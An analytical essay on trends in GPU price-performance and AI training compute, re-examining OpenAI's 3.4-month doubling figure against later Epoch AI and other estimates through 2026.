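All the GPUs in Bergal's data that could do half-precision arithmetic could also do single-precision. The units for each take up space on the chip, so adding more of one kind leaves less room for the other. Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts about this constraint. Bergal suggested that half precision might have been "catching up" as manufacturers gave it more of the chip, in which case its fast growth did not reflect more fundamental progress.

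A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a chip devoted entirely to one kind of arithmetic could do ten times as much of it per dollar after ten years. At the start, 95% of the chip's area is for single precision and 5% for half precision, and by the end the split is 50–50. Single-precision performance per dollar then grows only about fivefold, or tenfold every 14 years, while half-precision performance per dollar grows a hundredfold, or tenfold every five years. These rates are close to Bergal's, even though the underlying technology improved at a steady tenfold per decade. The half-precision rate also cannot last, because giving half precision the rest of the chip would only double its performance once more.

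Double precision (64-bit) provides some evidence that manufacturers make such trades. In AI Impacts' 2017 data, double-precision performance per dollar did not improve for five years and then got markedly worse. Many of the processors were up to 32 times slower at double precision or apparently could not do it at all. AI Impacts concluded that manufacturers were probably sacrificing double precision for single precision, and left double precision out of the overall trend. If single precision later lost space to half precision in the same way, Bergal's 17-year figure would understate progress.

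Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted that half precision had improved faster. They had half-precision speeds and prices for 91 GPUs, with a doubling time of about 2.3 years, not significantly different from their result for single precision. They attributed Bergal's much faster rate for fused multiply-adds to the small number of data points, nine in all. (They had themselves dropped the half-precision speeds of 20 GPUs, which were about 60 times slower than the single-precision speeds and looked like errors.)

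Nine points is a small sample, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's half-precision figures do not seem to include Tensor Cores, while Bergal's fused multiply-add series does. Their figures are better compared with Bergal's ordinary half-precision trend. Its doubling time of 3.0 years falls well within their interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years, so the two studies agree on this point.

In 2023 Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that half-precision arithmetic on Tensor Cores is about ten times as fast as ordinary single-precision arithmetic. At Bergal's single-precision rate, a tenfold gain would take 17 years, but anyone training a neural network on Tensor Cores could have it as soon as the software supported them. Single precision is still a common measure. The chart of GPU price-performance on Our World in Data (2025) shows peak 32-bit speed per inflation-adjusted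 dollar, with a note that AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

### Data-centre chips up to 2025

Most of the GPUs in the earlier samples were not the kind that large AI companies now buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, with prices for 68 of them. Its performance figures are for whichever units on a chip were fastest at a given precision, so they include Tensor Cores from the year Nvidia introduced them. Performance per dollar grew 31% a year at 32 bits, doubling every 2.5 years, and 41% a year at 16 bits, doubling every 2.0 years.

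These series also change their measure partway through. Nvidia's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. From 2020 their 32-bit series uses a Tensor Core format called TF32, which Epoch AI lists as a 19-bit format. Part of the measured growth therefore comes from calculating with fewer bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend combining the units in one trend by arguing that they compete for the same space on the chip. The combined trend is the right choice for measuring what an AI developer could buy each year, but it is less suitable for judging whether progress in the underlying technology has slowed.

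The speed of these GPUs grew faster than their performance per dollar because the GPUs became more expensive. At 32-bit precision, speed doubled every 1.67 years, or 0.60 doublings a year, while launch prices doubled every 5.03 years, or 0.20 doublings a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew by the difference, 0.40 doublings a year, and doubled every 2.5 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, and doing so would make the growth in performance per dollar somewhat faster.

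Two other estimates are close to this one. One is Epoch AI's, which Del Sozzo and colleagues report as 30% annual growth in performance per dollar, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Epoch AI counts costs differently. For leading data-centre GPUs, it divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, then adjusts for inflation with a producer price index.

The other comes from Martin Baily and colleagues, who used TechPowerUp's data on all classes of GPU, without Tensor Cores. They reported that the price of 32-bit speed fell about 24% a year, which would double performance per dollar every 2.5 years. However, Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the study as finding that speed rose 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which would make the doubling time 3.2 years.

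The newest Epoch AI estimate covers 24 types of AI chip from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other companies, and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no faster. Reduced precision alone therefore cannot explain this growth, although specialised units such as Tensor Cores still contribute to it.

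Three years is a short period, and growth during it was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, a 12-year doubling time, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The slowdown measured up to mid-2024 would have been worse than the one AI Impacts found. The growth rate also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300, which appeared in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016. That is a doubling time of 1.7 years, though it is based on just two chips.

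| Study | Chips | Measure of performance | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 95th percentile of Passmark's top 50, to 2017 | Passmark benchmark | 3.7 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs at active prices, 2011–2020 | Single precision | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs at active prices, 2015–2020 | Half-precision fused multiply-add | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Single precision | 2.5 years |
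| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPU of each month, 2006–2021 | Single precision | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, with Tensor Cores | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, with Tensor Cores | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, newest estimate | 24 types of AI chip, 2023–2025 | Speed multiplied by number of bits | 1.7 years |

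None of these doubling times is as short as the 1.2 years implied by the four-year rate. Bergal's figure for fused multiply-adds comes closest, and it covers the five years in which Tensor Cores arrived. The evidence for some slowdown is therefore fairly good, as long as the four-year rate describes the earlier period reasonably well. Most of the later estimates imply that growth fell to about half the old rate, but AI Impacts' estimates of 12 and 17 years for a tenfold improvement imply that it fell to a third or less.

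### Diminishing returns

A slower fall in prices could mean that chips were becoming harder to improve. AI Impacts mentioned reports that growth in processor clock speeds and the traditional version of Moore's law had already slowed. However, a slowdown is hard to see in the speed of data-centre GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of each year's best Nvidia GPU grew 69% a year, only slightly slower than the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when chip performance was improving fastest. But their launch prices also rose 23% a year, and their power consumption 9%.

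Chip prices can rise even when manufacturing costs do not. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earns a relatively high margin on its GPUs. Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI values at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. The comparison is unfair to Nvidia because outside buyers could not have bought the TPU at that price, but it suggests that strong demand and weak competition explain some of the apparent technological slowdown in the price data. The prices are also uncertain, because Nvidia typically does not announce official retail prices for its best data-centre GPUs and large customers negotiate their own.

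Diminishing returns may become more of a problem in future. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth rates they measured will continue, because many of the gains came from steps that a manufacturer can repeat only a few times, such as using fewer bits per number or joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and made chips about eight times faster, but only two more halvings are possible.

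## OpenAI's reconstruction of training compute from published papers

GPU prices are easy to look up, but in 2018 there was no comparable record of how much computation had been used to train AI systems, and many papers did not give a total. To calculate the 3.4-month doubling time in OpenAI's "AI and compute" post, Amodei and Hernandez first had to work out the totals from details the papers did give, such as the size of a neural network or the number of days it was trained.

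### The fifteen results

The chart in the post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, has 15 labelled results. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The chart starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two GPUs. It ends in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Most of the earlier results are also from image recognition. The later ones include Google's translation system, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, and Neural Architecture Search, in which a program designs and tests thousands of networks.

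OpenAI tried to estimate how many operations the hardware actually performed, not how many it could have performed at peak speed. It counted a multiply-add as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some software tools count it as one, so mixing the two conventions can cause a twofold error. OpenAI also counted operations on 16-bit and 32-bit numbers equally, and ignored ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks.

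### Counting operations

For most of the papers, OpenAI counted operations from the design of the network. During training, a network processes each example in two passes. The forward pass produces an answer, and the backward pass works out how each of the network's weights should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so together they take three times as much. Training compute is then

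add-multiplies per forward pass × 2 operations × 3 for both passes × examples × epochs,

where an epoch is one run through the whole training set.

This is easiest when a paper gives the number of operations in a forward pass, as the one on the image classifier ResNet does. OpenAI used 11.4 billion add-multiplies per pass, 1.2 million images and 128 epochs:

11.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 128 ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 operations.

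OpenAI reported this as 0.117 petaflop/s-days. (The exact product is 0.122, so there was some rounding along the way.)

If a paper describes only the layers of a network, an analyst can count the operations in each layer. OpenAI did this for DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. The first layer needs 1.23 million add-multiplies and the next two need 0.66 million each, about 2.5 million in total. DQN learned from 5 million batches of 32 examples, which gives a training compute of 0.000027 petaflop/s-days.

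### Estimating from GPU time

When a paper did not describe the network in enough detail, OpenAI started from the hardware:

number of GPUs × peak speed of each × days of training × utilization.

OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilization for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. It used a more specific figure when it had one, for example from talking to a paper's author.

AlexNet can be estimated both ways. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

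2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI's published figure is 0.0058. OpenAI also got 0.0054 by counting operations, using 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image, 1.2 million images and 90 epochs. The inputs it printed multiply to 0.0056, so the two methods agree even more closely than in its published figures.

The post includes calculations for 11 of the 15 results. All figures in the table are in petaflop/s-days.

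| Result | From counting operations | From GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Dropout | – | 0.0021 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | – | 0.0062 |
| DQN | 0.000027 | – |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| ResNet | 0.117 | – |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Xception | – | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |
| Neural Machine Translation | – | 79 |

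OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3. In the five cases with two estimates, the larger is at most 1.4 times the smaller, well within that target. This slightly overstates the agreement. For Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, OpenAI assumed 50% utilization; its usual 33% would have given 0.16 instead of 0.25. The calculation for Seq2Seq, an early translation network, also seems to contain an error, because the printed inputs multiply to 0.13, not 0.085. Neither problem matters much in a series that spans a factor of 300,000, although the utilization assumption greatly affects estimates of a training run's cost.

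The figure for Neural Machine Translation, Google's translation system, is much rougher. OpenAI had details of a research version that trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, which gives about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32, and got 79 petaflop/s-days. The true figure could be anywhere from 24 to 240, even if the rest of the calculation is right.

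### Results without published calculations

The post has no worked calculation for GoogLeNet, the Dota bot, AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. The last three are the only results from 2017, the chart's final year, so readers could not check any of that year's estimates from the post alone. OpenAI confirmed most of its estimates with the papers' authors but did not list which ones.

AlphaGo Zero's training compute would have been hard to estimate from its paper because, according to *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, DeepMind did not publish the number of machines that played the practice games. That analysis assumed an average of 211 moves per game and inferred that the smaller of two training runs needed 1,595 machines with a total of 6,380 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. The larger run used a bigger network and lasted about 40 days.

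Estimates based on chip time can go badly wrong when the description of the hardware is ambiguous. In the discussion under *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021), three people used the same basic method to estimate the training compute of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II. The highest estimate was 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Lyzhov thought this figure came from misreading how long each of about 600 agents had trained, and estimated 2 × 10^23. A third person later corrected Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10^22 because Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several. AlphaStar is not in OpenAI's sample, but the 40-fold range is far wider than OpenAI's target accuracy.

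### Checking the 300,000-fold increase

OpenAI reported that training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is 320,000 or 340,000 times AlexNet's, depending on which of the two AlexNet estimates is used, and both ratios are consistent with OpenAI's figure.

A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later, so the growth between the two systems agrees with the slope of the fitted line.

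The period is therefore just over five years, although people often describe the trend as running from 2012 to 2018. Spreading the same 300,000-fold increase over six full years would give a doubling time of 4.0 months. If the 3.4-month doubling time were applied to those six years, the increase would be 2.4 million-fold, which is eight times too large.

Errors in single estimates have a modest effect on the growth rate OpenAI calculated, and growth that fast would be obvious even in fairly poor data. If OpenAI had overestimated AlphaGo Zero's training compute by a factor of 3, the true increase would be 100,000-fold, or 16.6 doublings, and the doubling time over the same 62 months would be 3.7 months.

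### Corrections to the post

Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), a news report from the day after the post, gives the original doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law. AI Impacts copied the original wording without checking the calculations, so its page doesn't independently support the result, but it includes a caption that gives the fitted line's doubling time as 3.43 months. OpenAI therefore seems to have rounded 3.43 up to 3.5 at first and down to 3.4 later, without changing the data. Over 62 months, doubling every 3.5 months gives 215,000-fold growth and doubling every 3.4 months gives 309,000-fold growth, so the later figure fits the headline better.

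OpenAI made a larger change, marked as a correction, to the comparison with Moore's law. It replaced the 18-month doubling time with two years, which reduced the increase expected under Moore's law over the period from 12-fold to 7-fold. Over exactly 62 months, the increases would be 11-fold and 6-fold, so OpenAI probably measured to a slightly later date.

*The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before*, a 2019 news report, also uses the number seven, but in a different sense. Its headline compares doubling times. Moore's law's 24 months is about seven times AI compute's 3.4 months, so the line for AI compute is about seven times as steep on a logarithmic chart. The increase in compute itself was about 40,000 times as large as the one OpenAI attributed to Moore's law.

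### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

OpenAI divided the history into four eras, mostly according to how many chips researchers could use at once. Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, each with a speed of 1 to 2 teraflop/s (10^12 operations per second), for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.

From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs with speeds of 5 to 10 teraflop/s, for a total of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Researchers gained little from larger runs because of diminishing returns on data parallelism, in which each GPU processes different examples and the system combines the results into a single update of the network. Adding GPUs increases the number of examples behind each update, but beyond some point the extra examples barely improve it.

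In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around this limit for at least some applications. They learned to train on much larger batches of examples. In architecture search, they could train many candidate networks in parallel, and OpenAI's count for Neural Architecture Search covers 12,800 of them. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which the program searches for good moves and the network learns from them. Many machines can play these games at the same time. TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

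OpenAI's inputs for AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search are consistent with its view that more chips mattered more than better ones. AlexNet used 2 GPUs for 5.5 days. Neural Architecture Search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, each with 2.7 times the peak speed of AlexNet's GPUs. It therefore used about 5,400 times as much training compute, with a factor of 400 from the number of chips, 5.1 from the length of the run, and 2.7 from the speed of each chip.

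That supports OpenAI's ranking, but longer training runs, which OpenAI did not list as a cause, contributed more than faster chips. For Xception, an image classifier that trained for 30 days on 60 GPUs, the longer run and faster chips each contributed a factor of about 5.4, while the number of chips contributed a factor of 30. Chip speed is also only a rough guide to what better hardware contributed per dollar, because a faster chip may cost more.

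OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years because start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI and laboratories could combine several of the new ways to use chips in parallel. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, so they had, or could afford, many more chips than anyone had yet used for training. OpenAI accepted that cost and physics would eventually end the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, went further and used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) OpenAI did not estimate in the post how long anyone could afford such growth, but Carey and others later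 tried to calculate this.

### Older systems, 1959 to 2012

The 2019 addendum has eleven older results. They include the 1959 perceptron, NETtalk (which learned to pronounce English text), TD-Gammon (which played backgammon), and LeNet-5 (which read handwritten digits). OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, before the 3.4-month doubling trend began.

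Where possible, OpenAI rebuilt the old networks in software and had a program count the operations. The results are still less certain than the later ones, because computers varied more and many papers left out details of the hardware. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude, which is good enough for a trend this long, as it is for the long-run price records. A tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time from 2 years to 2.3 or 1.8.

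OpenAI noted that the usual booms and busts in AI funding hardly appear in the data. But the chart covers only systems that learn, and leaves out expert systems, which follow rules written by people and attracted much of the investment in that period. OpenAI suggested that the slow growth reflected both the limits of available computers and how much researchers were willing to spend on larger experiments, but it did not think the data supported a strong conclusion. It recommended that governments increase funding for academic AI research, because some kinds of work were becoming too expensive for universities.

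The addendum extended the chart only further into the past. OpenAI repeated the 3.4-month figure and described the modern era as lasting "from 2012 to now", but the newest system on the chart was still AlphaZero from December 2017, although BERT, GPT-2 and AlphaStar had appeared since. The addendum therefore did not test whether the fast trend had continued through 2018 and 2019. Later estimates from larger samples suggested slower growth.

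### How much the slope depends on a few results

With 15 points, one or two unusual systems can noticeably change the fitted line. A rough check uses the 11 published estimates and Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Each value is dated to when the result first appeared, and where OpenAI gave two estimates, the check uses their average. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these 12 values gives a doubling time of 3.2 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Without AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time is 3.6 months.

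DQN affects the trend as much as AlphaGo Zero does. It used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet, which came out a year earlier, so it lowers the early part of the line and makes the slope steeper. Leaving out only DQN also raises the doubling time from 3.2 months to 3.6, and leaving out both raises it to 4.1. Over five years, the change from 3.2 to 4.1 months reduces the implied growth from 360,000-fold to about 24,000-fold.

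It is not clear why OpenAI included DQN in its sample. The post separately lists important results that needed only modest compute, which OpenAI left out of its analysis. One of them, the 2014 translation paper *Learning to Align and Translate*, used 0.018 petaflop/s-days, more than 600 times as much as DQN. DQN was well known, but unlike AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, it did not use a lot of compute for its time.

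AlphaGo Zero is also atypical of machine learning, because most of its training compute went into simulating games to create data, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, distorted the trend for the largest models by themselves, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. OpenAI's chart stops just after AlphaGo Zero, so it includes the jump but not the years in which other systems caught up. AlphaZero appeared two months later and came from the same research programme, so it is not independent evidence that the whole field had reached that scale.

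A sample chosen for heavy compute favours exceptional projects. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting runs, because outliers tend to dominate them. Such runs reflect expensive attempts to advance the state of the art more than the growth of compute across the field.

The largest runs are still the right ones to study for OpenAI's purpose, tracking the best models, and for forecasting the most that anyone will spend on a single run. However, a trend line fitted to a few record-setting runs is a poor basis for predicting the next one, particularly if the latest came from a company willing to spend far more than the others.

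The sample also could not include runs that companies did not disclose. OpenAI thought that other applications as large as AlphaGo Zero might already exist in commercial products. If they did, the chart understated the scale of the largest runs, and it could also have shown the wrong growth rate if the share of runs that companies disclosed had changed over those years.

The chart also does not measure how much compute important research needed. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models such as GPT-3, in June 2017. OpenAI lists it among results that used modest amounts of compute, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about as much as VGG and Seq2Seq had used in 2014. AlphaGo Zero, which appeared four months after the transformer, used about 20,000 times as much compute as the transformer did.

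## Larger samples of training runs and the 3.4-month figure

Later studies with more models found that training compute had doubled about every five to six months since the early 2010s. For the years OpenAI studied, a sample twice as large gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months was a reasonable measurement of that period. Growth then slowed, and by 2025 OpenAI's 2018 trend line was thousands of times too high.

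### The 2022 dataset

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 machine learning systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example because it had more than 1,000 citations or was historically important. The researchers chose models from 2020 onwards subjectively, because these had had little time to collect citations.

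They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods. Before fitting trends, they removed a few models that had used far less compute than others of their time. These models often came from unusual areas such as poker. OpenAI had no such rule and kept DQN, whose low compute made OpenAI's trend line steeper.

Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% interval 17.0 to 29.3), close to the two years that OpenAI found for older systems. After 2010, compute for most models doubled every 5.7 months. From late 2015, they saw a separate group of large-scale models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, that used roughly 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute in this group doubled every 9.9 months.

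Starting the fast era in 2010 rather than 2012 changes the doubling time by only 0.1 months. The researchers first picked the members of the large-scale group by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds gave similar growth rates, but the researchers were not confident that these models were a separate category.

### Why the two growth rates differ

Sevilla and colleagues also compared their result with OpenAI's by splitting their data at AlphaZero, the last system on OpenAI's chart, and fitting a separate trend to each part.

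| Period | Models included | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | Without large-scale models | 24 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) |
| Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | Large-scale only | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | Without large-scale models | 47 | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
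| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | Large-scale only | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | Without large-scale models | 72 | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |

Most of the gap comes from OpenAI's earlier end date. With OpenAI's period and 31 models instead of 15, the doubling time rises from 3.4 months to 3.7. Adding the next four years raises it to 5.7. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that treating the large-scale models separately would also be enough to explain the difference, but their figures don't support this. Without those models, the doubling time for OpenAI's period is 4.5 months, about halfway between 3.4 and 5.7, and over the longer period leaving them out makes no difference.

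The interval for the 31 models, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes both 3.4 and 5.7 months. Five years of data were therefore too few to distinguish the two rates, even with twice as many models as OpenAI had.

A slowdown after 2017 explains only part of the effect of the end date. Doubling every 3.7 months until December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards would give an average of 4.0 months, not 5.7. The rest comes from a break between the two fitted lines. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. This drop makes a single line through all the data flatter than either of the two separate lines.

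AlphaGo Zero and its relatives account for some of the drop because they raised the end of the earlier line, but the line for the other models also drops, by about fivefold. The later sample has twice as many models in fewer years, so it probably includes more systems of modest size. If so, part of the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months comes from which models were included rather than from how fast laboratories were scaling up.

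The measured growth rate also depends on the mix of applications. From 2009 to 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months in computer vision and every 4.8 months in language. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend in games. OpenAI's slope therefore partly reflects the shift in its sample from image classifiers to game-playing programs.

OpenAI was interested in the largest runs. The closest match in the 2022 data is the set of models that each used more compute than any earlier model. For the seven such models from 2009 to 2016, the doubling time was 7.2 months, with an interval of 3.1 to 11.9 months. From 2016 to 2022, it was 7.5 months without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. With these two included, the paper gives 8.5 months in a table and about a year in the text.

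The large-scale models are the only group in the comparison whose growth clearly slowed, with the doubling time rising from 3.0 to 8.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues suggested possible reasons including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of training one model across many machines, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. They also warned that the slowdown might be noise. Later data are more consistent with noise or a temporary cause. In 2024 Epoch AI found that compute was growing four- to fivefold a year for both notable models in general and the largest ones. A doubling time of 9.9 months would mean only 2.3-fold growth a year.

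### AlphaGo Zero and the pause after 2017

In early 2021 Lyzhov argued that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used only slightly more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a run on the trend line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

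The length of this pause depends on which estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is used. Carey's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days equals 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI now lists the system at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less.

The likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 report by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that choosing one move in a practice game took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training the network on that move took 10^11 FLOP, or 540 times less. An estimate that leaves out the practice games will therefore be hundreds of times lower than one that includes them.

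Erben and colleagues would count the games toward training compute. The program chose its moves with its current network, so the positions would be much less useful for training a different one. This supports OpenAI's high figure as a measure of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. The figure is less suitable for comparison with AlexNet, which learned from photographs that people had already collected and labelled without using training compute.

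Most of the pause disappears with Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero. The largest run up to the end of 2017 would then be Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP) 44 months later, which is a doubling every 7.9 months. With Carey's figure, the record doubled only once in the 31 months before GPT-3.

Training compute still grew quickly before 2017, despite the lower figure. Google's translation system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, which is a doubling every 3.5 months.

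Most of OpenAI's other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Ten of OpenAI's 11 published calculations have a counterpart in Epoch AI's current list, and nine of those agree within a factor of about 1.5. The exception is the translation network Seq2Seq, for which Epoch AI's estimate of training compute is about seven times higher. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because Epoch AI uses much the same methods and may have taken some of its figures from OpenAI.

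### Ten years at each rate

The difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months becomes very large in a long forecast. Ten years is 120 months:

120 ÷ 3.4 = 35.3 doublings, or growth by a factor of 4 × 10^10.

120 ÷ 5.7 = 21.1 doublings, or growth by a factor of 2 × 10^6.

The first forecast is about 19,000 times higher, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Even within the 95% interval around the 5.7-month figure, 4.9 to 6.8 months, forecasts differ by up to two orders of magnitude after ten years.

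The choice between the two growth rates shifts the dates for the biological anchors by years. GPT-3's compute would have to grow by 4.5 orders of magnitude to reach 10^28 FLOP, roughly the median of the lifetime anchor. Without better algorithms, that would take 4.2 years at OpenAI's rate and 7.1 at the slower one. Reaching the evolution anchor's median of 10^41 FLOP would take 16.5 or 27.6 years. Neither rate could continue that long without enormous spending, so these figures only show how sensitive the dates are to the assumed growth rate.

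### Growth since 2020 and the largest known run

In the newest measurement, from the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year.

| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known results, 2012–2017 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
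| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 notable models, 2012–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable and frontier models, 2010–2024 | 4- to 5-fold | 5.2–6.0 months |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2025 | 428 notable models from 2010 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Leading language models from 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

(For the 428 notable models, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold growth in its headline and 4.7-fold in its regression results. The table uses the second figure.)

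These estimates are not independent, because Sevilla and several co-authors went on to build Epoch AI's database. The definition of a notable model has also changed. The citation threshold on Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page has risen from 1,000 to 5,000, and models that were expensive to train now also qualify. The exact cut-off seems to matter little, at least for the leading models, since Epoch AI found no significant difference in growth between samples of the top 5, 10 or 15.

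Estimates for individual models have become less certain as companies publish less. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, its best-documented figures should be correct within a factor of 3, but its most speculative ones only within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is in the speculative group. When a company gives too few details, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores.

Such errors are too small to hide growth at the 2018 rate, a doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI reports that the compute of the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth per year. The 2018 rate would have produced 1.2 million-fold growth in that time, 120 times as much.

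The largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a billion times AlexNet's compute. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, nearly 13 years after AlexNet, which implies an average of one doubling every 5.1 months.

Lyzhov's estimate can be used to extend OpenAI's line to the same date. By that estimate, the line stood at about 100 times GPT-3's compute in spring 2021, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling every 3.4 months for another 51 months multiplies that by 2^15, which gives 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's total. Starting instead from Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which was well above the fitted line, would give about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, or 50,000 times Grok 4's total.

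No company could have carried out a training run of 10^30 FLOP. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 half-precision operations per second, so at 40% utilization the data centre would need more than 50 years to finish the run.

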